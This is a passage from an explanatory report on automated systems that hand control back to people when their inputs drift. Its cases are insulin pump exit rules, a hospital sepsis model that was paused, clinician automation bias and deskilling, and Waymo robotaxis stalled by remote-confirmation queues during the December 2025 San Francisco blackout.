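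Both were before-and-after comparisons without a control group. Berget and Lal also found that patients who used automatic mode more had lower HbA1c, but people who look after their diabetes carefully are probably also better at keeping the automation running. Automatic mode itself may account for only part of the difference.

### Exit rules that are sensible one at a time

There is a good case for the 670G's caution. *Blood glucose monitoring devices for type 1 diabetes* reports an average sensor error of 10.6% in the pump's 90-day trial, so some individual readings could be much further off. If the sensor read 250 mg/dL when the true value was 120, the software could keep adding insulin for hours. The 35% rule responds only to a discrepancy more than three times the average error, so it is not oversensitive. In Medtronic's trials of the 670G, no one had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously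 low glucose) or ketoacidosis while automatic mode was enabled. But no comparison group wore a 670G with fewer exit rules, so the trials can't show how much of this safety came from the exits.

The wearer has to deal with the interruptions from all the rules combined. If six rules each interrupt automatic mode once a fortnight, the wearer gets 156 interruptions a year, many of which require a fingerstick and some of which come at night. An engineer reviewing one rule sees only 26, which may seem acceptable for catching a faulty sensor. As with any monitor, relaxing one threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed faults, and it leaves the other five rules unchanged.

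Designers also have to count abandonment as a harm of the rules. For the adults in Medtronic's trial, five percentage points of time in range came to 1.2 hours a day. If strict exits drove away 30 of every 100 such users, the group would lose 36 hours in range every day. That loss might be worth accepting to prevent a few comas, but a designer who counts only the faults each rule catches won't make the comparison. The clothes shop could make the same mistake if it added a demotion rule after every incident and never counted how often its clerks had to restore the refund agent. After enough restorations, a manager would probably turn the agent off for good or disable the monitor.

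None of these studies measured how many exits were false demotions. When the pump exits because a calibration is overdue, for instance, the sensor may still be working well. To count false demotions, researchers would have to take blood samples during exits and check whether the sensor was still accurate enough for automatic dosing.

Training seems to make the work more bearable. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports no dropouts and 85.6% use of automatic mode after a year. The patients had gone through a selection and training protocol, which began with a week of using only the sensor. The study can't separate the effect of training from the effect of choosing suitable families.

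### Later pumps with fewer exits

Medtronic's next pump, the 770G, used the 670G's algorithm in new hardware. It kept the 90-minute limit and the five-hour wait after a reset, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*. Medtronic made a larger change with the 780G, whose algorithm it designed to exit automatic mode less often and to give correction boluses automatically.

Carlson and colleagues tested this algorithm for about 90 days on 157 people aged 14 to 75. Participants spent 94.9% of their time in automatic mode, with 1.2 exits a week. They switched it off themselves 0.3 times a week. Safe Basal timed out 0.3 times a week because of a missing calibration and 0.2 times because the sensor had expired. The device forced those timeouts because the wearer hadn't completed a task, so they aren't clearly system-triggered or user-initiated. *MiniMed 780G advanced hybrid closed-loop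 system performance in Egyptian patients* reported a similar 1.0 exits a week outside a trial, of which the system triggered 0.4 and users 0.5. Because forced exits are this rare, users' own decisions account for a large share of the total.

The trial used the same sensor model as the 670G, the Guardian Sensor 3, but the pump's new software apparently led to far fewer exits. This weakens the argument that the sensor's inaccuracy made the older pump's frequent exits necessary. The comparison is rough because Carlson's participants had all used a pump for more than six months, unlike the children who had switched from injections, and the trial excluded anyone with recent severe hypoglycaemia.

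None of the participants had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis during 14,134 days (about 39 person-years) with the new algorithm. The true rate could still be as high as one event per 13 person-years (the upper 95% limit), so the trial can't rule out a modest increase in rare emergencies. It also had no control group, and several of its authors worked for Medtronic.

The randomised FLAIR trial provides a better comparison, testing both algorithms for 12 weeks each in 113 adolescents and young adults. Time in range was 57% at the start, 63% with the 670G and 67% with the newer algorithm, which also produced fewer alerts. Time with low glucose was similar, though one participant had a severe episode while using the newer algorithm. The newer algorithm changed both the dosing and the exit rules, so the trial shows that the redesign worked as a whole but not how much the exit rules contributed.

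More recent results are also good. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes of the MiniMed 780G System*, from 2025, tested the pump with a newer disposable sensor, and participants spent over 93% of their time in automatic mode. Time in range rose from 54.4% to 71.4% in young people and from 66.5% to 80.2% in adults. Time below range didn't change significantly in adults but rose from 1.6% to 1.9% in young people, an increase of about four minutes a day. *Long-term use of Minimed 780G in children and adolescents*, also from 2025, found that improvements lasted two years.

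Fewer people may be giving up automated pumps too. In *Real-World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026), four of 80 young people (5%) went back to injections within six months, mainly because they had difficulty accepting the device. The Colorado figure was 30%, but it counts everyone who stopped using automatic mode, including any who kept the pump.

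## Hospital prediction models: silent operation, visible advice and clinicians working alone

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped showing staff the alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital, and nurses reported that the model was alerting too often. The model came from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, and had only ever given advice. The hospital withdrew that advice, whereas the demotions of the autopilot and the pump removed their authority to act.

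People also made the decision to pause. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the decision to the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates the pause to between three and four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 patient.

In one respect, this case is closer to input drift than the flight 447 and insulin pump cases are, because the instruments were working and the change was in the patients. The correct prediction for the same inputs had probably changed too. Digital Health Insights describes how the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis shifted, since a feverish patient might now have COVID-19 instead.

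### More alerts from fewer patients

Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four US health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
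| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. This accounts for part of the rise in the last column. If the missing patients had triggered no alerts, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to 14%. But removing patients can't add alerts, and the daily number rose by 43% between the third week before and the third week after. At least 410 of the 1,363 alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than the earlier ones, or whom the model scored as sicker.

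Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were correct. Many may have been, since more than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave died or needed intensive care. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

The model had performed badly even before the pandemic. A Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospitalisations found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Digital Health Insights. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12% of the model's positive predictions were correct. The hospitalisations took place in 2018 and 2019, although Digital Health Insights connects the results with the pandemic. Even if the old mix of patients had returned, the model would still have been weak.

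Counting alerts would probably have revealed the change sooner than the nurses' complaints did. A hospital with 1,000 patients and an average alert rate would normally get about 94 alerts a day, with a chance variation of about nine. Two weeks after the first case, and about a week before Michigan's pause, it would have had about 152. That would be a clear increase even if the count normally varied twice as much as chance predicts. The count wouldn't have shown whether the model was wrong or the patients were sicker.

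The total number of patients in the study doesn't drop when the alerts stop, so the model apparently kept scoring Michigan's patients, which would mean it was in shadow operation. Wong and colleagues don't report whether the hospital used those scores to decide when to bring the alerts back. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee with technical and clinical expertise and agree with the developer on a checklist and continuing monitoring.

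### Silent trials

In medicine, a test in shadow operation is called a silent trial. The model makes predictions about patients in real time, and the clinicians treating those patients don't see the predictions. Hospitals usually run a silent trial before a model goes live, but they can also run one after withdrawing its alerts.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant has obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage. Its developers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen infant with the condition a higher score than one without it. The AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The developers found that the infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the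 AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

The format problem is like the courier's new date format in the clothes shop example, while the change in ages is input drift in the strict sense. The silent trial let the developers find both before any doctor relied on a score.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, proposes that silent evaluations also check calibration (for example, whether the event happens to about 10% of patients given a 10% risk), missing data, delays, results for subgroups, and how often the model is used on patients it can't support. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, also from 2026, adds that hospitals should decide in advance who reviews unusable scans and uncertain outputs. It says its proposals rest on general guidance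 because nobody has completed comparable trials for Alzheimer's disease.

A silent trial can also show whether the model detects anything that staff miss. Michigan's model rarely did, according to Digital Health Insights. But a silent trial records no clinician responses to the advice, so it can't show whether they would ignore a correct warning or act on it too late to help. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis system, TREWS, over more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This is uncertain evidence that the alerts helped, since clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway.

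Nor does a silent log show what would have happened if clinicians had done something else. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper on developing clinical AI, recommends causal off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of a model's recommendations from records of what clinicians did. One common version computes

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i = m(x_i)\}}{e(a_i \mid x_i)}\, y_i,$$

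where $x_i$ describes patient $i$, $a_i$ is what the clinician did, $m(x_i)$ is what the model recommended, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $e(a_i \mid x_i)$ is how often clinicians choose that action for such patients. The formula keeps only the cases in which the clinician happened to do what the model recommended, and gives rare choices more weight. Suppose the model advises against antibiotics for 100 similar patients, and doctors withheld them from ten. Each of the ten then counts ten times. The estimate is misleading if the doctors had a reason for choosing those ten that isn't in the record, and if they withheld antibiotics from nobody, the records contain no answer at all.

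Expert review is another option. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 past encounters. For each encounter, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from one of two models or from the decisions actually made. They marked what they disagreed with and what was missing. This kind of review can assess advice that nobody followed, but it measures whether experts agree with the advice, and experts can share the same mistakes.

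### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Successful treatment can make a good model look bad. Suppose that, without early treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would go into septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, and that early treatment prevents shock in half of the patients who would otherwise develop it. The model flags 160 patients, including 80 of these 100. Without the model's help, clinicians recognise 40 of the 100 in time to treat them early, including 32 the model has flagged. If clinicians can see the flags, they also treat every flagged patient.

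| Situation | Shocks among flagged patients | Shocks among other patients | Flags that look correct | Shocks that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets early treatment | 80 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Clinicians see the flags | 40 | 16 | 25% | 71% |
| Shadow operation | 64 | 16 | 40% | 80% |

All three rows use the same model. When clinicians see the flags, the hospital has 56 shocks instead of 80. Half of the correct flags then look like false alarms because the treatment worked, and every flag would if the treatment always worked.

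This can make an automatic switch oscillate. Suppose the hospital hides the flags when fewer than 30% of them look correct and shows them again above 35%. With the flags visible, the monitor measures 25%, so the switch hides them. Once they are hidden, the figure rises to 40%, so the switch shows them again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Separate thresholds prevented this in Phan and colleagues' rover, but they don't help here because the measurement depends on whether clinicians can see the flags.

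The hospital should therefore compare a model in shadow operation with the silent trial it ran before launch, and a visible model with an earlier period of visible advice. It can also score the model against something measured before treatment takes effect, such as a blood test taken when the model flags a patient. *AI as an intervention* suggests a similar approach for silent trials, using an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters.

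Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Hospitals often identify suspected infections by searching their records for orders of antibiotics and blood cultures. If a false alert prompts a doctor to order both, the hospital may count the alert as correct.

### The case for showing a drifting model's advice

A model may still be useful after drift makes it worse. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, which had been trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the drift led to one more missed case and seven more false alarms. A hospital that hid this model's warnings would lose all the correct ones to avoid a fairly modest increase in errors.

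Those warnings may save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alert systems than without (relative risk 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). If 14 of every 100 patients die without alerts, that is two to three fewer deaths per 100 with them. However, the finding is an association, and it concerns alert systems in ordinary use rather than drifting ones. In 2021 Wong and colleagues still considered it unproven that such systems reliably improve outcomes.

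Alerts also take up staff time, and sepsis models raise many false ones even without drift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of 31,951 hospitalisations, found six false alerts for every true one at the chosen threshold. A nurse who already dismisses six out of seven alerts may start to dismiss all of them if drift increases the number of false alerts. Showing the advice would then have little benefit.

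### What clinicians do with wrong advice

The main reason to hide the advice is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow it even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

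| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The sequence resembles drift, because the readers learned to trust the advice while it was good and then kept following it when it was wrong. The flight director's bars on flight 447 also had a long record of being right. But the table overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice, because the readers' results with correct suggestions include any help those suggestions gave. The review warns against applying the numbers directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

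The figures allow a rough estimate of how often advice can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Assume that inexperienced readers would rate 70% of mammograms correctly without any suggestion. If a share $e$ of the suggestions is wrong, the readers' accuracy is $79.7 - 59.9e$ per cent, which falls below 70% once $e$ exceeds about 16%. At the 30% error rate in the experiment, they would rate only 62% correctly. A hospital would need to know the current error rate to use this calculation, and it doesn't know that rate right after a drift alarm.

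*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readers with and without AI. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans both ways. The AI marked some harmless features as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in a blood vessel). Without AI, inexperienced readers rated the scans with these features as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false marks they did so in only seven. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The result for very experienced readers is more encouraging than the mammography study, but with nine readers across three levels of experience, it could easily reflect a few individuals.

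It is hard to tell automation bias from an ordinary mistake without a comparison with unaided clinicians. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but a trainee might have given the same wrong answer alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, confident text from generative models makes people more likely to accept bad advice, though none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

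### Clinicians who are used to having the software

Hiding the advice leaves patients with clinicians who may have lost some of their skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, which then switched on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after.

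The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the missed adenomas were probably less dangerous ones.

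With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would show a gain of 2.9 points, although detection was no better than before the centres bought the software. If a hospital used its old figures to plan for a demotion, it would expect its doctors to find adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, but they might find them in 22.4%.

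This was an observational study, and something other than lost skill may have caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69), but they couldn't adjust for everything. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the introduction of AI to 1,382 afterwards, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. That would also explain why the rate with AI was below the original rate, though doctors who rely on the software could also have searched less carefully when they had it. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest declines, which could be partly regression to the mean. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence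 in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply practise a task less when software does it well, and focus on other parts of the examination instead. They regard this as dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the software off. Budzyń and two of his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs trials to establish whether the effect is real.

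After the Polish centres introduced the software, doctors still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If the decline was real, working without AI about half the time didn't prevent it.

Later studies are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how many examinations found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

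| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was gone. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, so the trial doesn't rule out a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish decline.

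Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss might then fade once the software is gone. If so, clinicians would perform worst in the first days or weeks after a hospital withdraws a model.

A Japanese study doesn't fit that explanation well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre who worked both with and without AI for three years. Their detection rate without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who were good at the start improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the team included developers of the software. It also says that the Polish decline mainly affected less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included none. Doctors may also improve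 over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

Detection rates may not be the right measure. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East observe that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 and 16, and considers differences between the patients a more likely cause, since the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, a size at which the software should make little difference. That seems plausible, but a doctor's adenoma count can still improve while something more important, such as cancer detection, gets worse.

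Losing the software may reduce detection even if doctors' skills have not faded. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that access to AI increased detection regardless of doctors' skill, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from it, so the harm from withdrawing it probably varies a good deal between hospitals.

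### Collecting evidence for restoration

The sepsis example can show how much harm each arrangement does when nobody knows whether the model still works. Suppose drift has made the flags random, so that the model marks only 16 of the 100 patients who would go into shock. Clinicians who see the flags also pay less attention to unflagged patients, and recognise one in five of those in danger instead of two in five.

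| Arrangement | Shocks per 1,000 patients if the model still works | Shocks if the flags are random | Evidence for restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible advice | 56 | 84 | How clinicians respond, but with outcomes that treatment has altered |
| Shadow operation | 80 | 80 | How well the model predicts, but not how clinicians would respond |
| Model off | 80 | 80 | How well clinicians manage alone |
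| Visible on random days | 68 | 82 | The effect of showing the advice |

On these assumptions, showing the advice prevents 24 cases of shock if the model works and causes four if it doesn't. That favours showing it unless the model is very likely to be broken. But random flags would lead to early treatment for 144 patients who don't need it, compared with 80 before. And if clinicians stopped checking patients without a flag altogether, there would be 92 cases of shock instead of 84. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much less clinicians check patients without a flag. Studies using mammograms or brain scans with false marks can't measure this for sepsis.

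Silent operation is safer when the advice is bad, but it can take a long time to show how well a model performs. In the 2026 study of 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% involved sepsis and the model detected 62% of those cases. A hospital would need about 360 sepsis cases, or about 11,000 hospitalisations, to estimate that detection rate to within five percentage points. With 30,000 admissions a year, that would take over four months. In spring 2020, the patient population changed within three weeks, so a silent trial might have produced a precise estimate that no longer applied to the hospital's current patients.

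The results also depend on the clinicians. If they have lost skill and recognise only 20 of the 100 patients in time instead of 40, early treatment prevents fewer of the outcomes the model predicted. The share of flags that look correct in shadow operation then rises from 40% to 45%, and the hospital might restore a model that hasn't improved.

Showing the advice on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, avoids some of these problems. The hospital can compare patients' outcomes on days with and without the advice, and doesn't have to decide whether any single flag was correct. The comparison still measures the benefit against clinicians as they are now, so the hospital also needs their results from before the model was introduced. Such a test should probably begin only after a silent period has shown that the model isn't plainly broken. The 2026 review of heart-rhythm treatment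 recommends a similar order for new models, with silent evaluation first, then a small study of how clinicians use the advice, and then a randomised trial.

The small study could start with very experienced clinicians, who resisted wrong advice best in both imaging experiments. That would limit the harm if the model is still faulty. But if these clinicians are like the experienced doctors in Norway, they may also gain little from good advice, and the hospital could conclude that the model isn't worth restoring even though its junior staff would benefit from it.

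## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for human confirmation

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were driving in the area. The cars could cross junctions with dark signals on their own, but sometimes they waited for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. That evening the workers received far more requests than they could answer, and cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

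The inputs really had changed, as in the hospitals, and no sensor was at fault. But no monitor compared the inputs with a baseline. Each car gave up its authority one junction at a time, because it was uncertain. The remote worker acted as an approval gate, although the car could reject the worker's answer. The engineers had planned for dark signals, but not for so many at once.

### From the first dark signals to the suspension

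The fullest account is Waymo (2026), a filing made on 30 January with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. The table also includes the utility's outage times, from Smart Cities Dive, and Waymo's exchanges with a newspaper and the mayor, from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

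| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 1:09 pm | The utility's main outage begins |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
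| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

According to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, as saying that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", just as the city went dark. If she meant nightfall, shortly before 5 pm, rather than the start of the outage, the two accounts agree. The filing doesn't explain why the surge came four hours into the outage, but darkness and evening traffic are both plausible reasons.

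Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had interrupted mobile phone service and cut the cars off from the remote staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested that the cars might have rejected the staff's answers, or that the company might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once there were too many. Waymo's account confirms that there were too many requests but doesn't describe how well the company sorted them.

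### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds, the length at which the CPUC counts a stop as a "stoppage event" if the car can't proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars manually. This is consistent with the count by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) of at least 63 manual retrievals, which is just under 4% of the stops.

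SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. This is almost twice the number of cars Waymo had in the area, so the agency probably mistook a count of stops for a count of cars. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo says the count includes waits caused by other drivers and ordinary congestion. It adds that an expert would have to review each stop to be sure the car needed help.

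Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals the same day. Even if each long stop that ended with the car driving on was at a different dark signal, such stops preceded at most 22% of those crossings, so most crossings went fairly smoothly. But the 1,593 stops still add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars, and probably much more, since each lasted at least two minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

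A few badly placed cars did much of the harm. SFCTA reports that at least three hindered emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo declines to speculate about the emergency services' experience and mentions only two cars that first responders moved by hand. That count doesn't measure the disruption, because a car can block an ambulance without first responders moving it.

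City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At the hearing, Waymo also blamed the surge in requests from cars for the slow answers on the hotline, which delayed the people who could have told it which cars were blocking a fire engine. Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted the company had not performed well and said it now keeps a line open for large events.

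### Why spare staff were not enough

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The 70 include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services. The workers answer questions that the cars send, but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo hasn't given a staffing figure for the night of the blackout, and two weeks after publishing these numbers, its representatives declined to give the supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars.

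A ratio like this can be adequate if cars run into difficulty independently of one another. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars with 80 remote workers, each request takes a worker one minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help once an hour, so about 13 requests arrive each minute and keep 13 workers busy. That number varies by chance, typically by about four either way. A minute with 80 requests would practically never happen, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the company employed too many remote workers.

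In a blackout the cars all have the same difficulty. Suppose each one now asks after every five minutes of driving. If nobody had to queue, a car would need six minutes for each round of driving and asking, and 133 requests would arrive a minute. The staff can clear only 80, so cars pile up until there are few enough still driving to generate 80 requests a minute. If $k$ is the number of cars held up, then

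$$\frac{800-k}{5} = 80, \qquad k = 400.$$

When 400 cars are stopped and workers release 80 each minute, a car is stopped for five minutes, four in the queue and one while a worker deals with it. Half the fleet is stopped even though every worker is busy and no car is broken.

| Driving time between requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars held up at any time | Time held up per request |
|---|---|---|---|
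| 60 minutes | 13 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 73 | 73 | About 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 80 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 80 | 640 | 8 minutes |

The difference between the second and third rows is large because the staff reach their limit somewhere between the two. Halving the number of requests per mile would free more than 300 cars. To free nearly as many by hiring, the company would need over 133 workers, ten times as many as are busy on a normal day. It would also have little time to call in extra staff. If all the cars started to ask for confirmation every five minutes, about 350 would be held up within ten minutes.

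The situation on real streets is worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a stopped car blocks others. Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A worker who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that can't move because another Waymo in front of it is still waiting for confirmation. The company then has to treat the cars as a group and first release the one blocking the others.

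The A330 had its own crew and each insulin pump had a wearer who could take over, but robotaxis share their human fallback, so it fails when many cars need it at once. The blackout also affected other parts of the fallback, since Waymo's facilities lost power. If the mobile network had failed too, as the experts first suspected it had, extra workers would not have helped.

Stopping was also a poor fallback. The car had no driver who could take over at a few seconds' notice, and a car waiting in a traffic lane is hardly in a safe state. Smith argues that this should affect how engineers classify the system. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

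### Letting the cars ask less

Waymo's two main remedies address the number of requests. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The second lets the company mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there are informed of the outage and send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, the company's product director, says that cars in a regional outage no longer need to contact remote staff about dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

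The second remedy gives the cars more authority when conditions are abnormal, which is the opposite of demotion, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 2,000 is out, and that a car fails to see the light on one working signal in 2,000, perhaps because of glare. A signal that looks dark is then about equally likely to be out or working, so it makes sense to ask a person. If the car knows that 80% of the signals nearby have lost power, the chance that a dark-looking signal is out rises above 99.9%, so the car has better grounds for acting on the same camera image.

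The argument depends on where Waymo draws the boundary of the blackout. On a street where only 5% of signals are out, about one in 100 apparently dead signals would still be working, and a car that treated it as a four-way stop might set off on red. The camera could also make more errors at night without street lamps. Waymo would need to draw the boundary narrowly and remove it as soon as the power returned.

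Waymo's published numbers don't show how much the confirmations improved safety. The company introduced them as a precaution early in its deployment. If remote workers nearly always approved what the car was about to do, removing the step would make little difference to safety. If they rejected one request in 50, removing it could have let through more than a hundred bad decisions in a day with 7,000 crossings, assuming one request per crossing. The 96% of long stops that ended with the car driving on could fit either case, because the car may have moved only after a worker corrected it.

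*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. It also describes a case in which confirmation made things worse. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The car followed this advice even though companies say their cars ignore dangerous advice. Staff rushing through a queue may well make such mistakes more often.

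The surge alert seems the safer of the two changes, because it gives nobody new authority. It monitors drift by counting requests for help instead of examining what the cameras see. In the invented fleet, a jump from 13 requests a minute to more than 80 would be obvious almost at once. But the alert Waymo describes concerns dead traffic signals. An alert on all requests would also give warning of a flood or an earthquake.

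### Suspending the service sooner

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Smart Cities Dive reported that he also called the failure entirely foreseeable.

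The city had complained for years about stationary robotaxis. Its fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars in 2023 by early August, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The blackout was new in that the cars stopped at the same time.

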